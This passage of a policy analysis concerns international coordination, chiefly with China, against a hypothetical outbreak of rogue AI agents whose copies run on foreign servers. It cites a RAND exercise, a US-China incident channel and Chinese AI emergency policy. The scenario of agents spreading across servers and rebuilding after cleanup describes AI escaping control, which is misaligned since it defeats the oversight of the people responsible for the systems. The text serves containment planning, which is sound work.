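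China would be the hardest case. It has had a legal-assistance agreement with the United States since 2001, but either country can refuse a request that it thinks would harm its security. Even if the United States and the Netherlands cleaned all their servers, the agents on the 200 servers in China could rebuild the outbreak.

Players in every run of RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI agent. The United States announced an AI-incident channel with China in September 2026. Its usefulness in the example outbreak would depend on whether it covers agents that neither government launched, and whether the people who answer can reach the police and the hosting companies. A warning could include the model file's fingerprint and a description of the copies' behaviour without revealing how the NSA had found them.

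China has its own reasons to prepare for such a call. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo to establish "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that AI developers' safety policies, which set out tests for dangerous abilities and planned responses to them, closely match the preparatory stages of China's emergency system. That similarity could make it easier to agree in advance on what each side would do after a warning. Agreeing to share disks would be harder, because each government might suspect the other of having launched the copies, and the disks might contain evidence confirming that suspicion.
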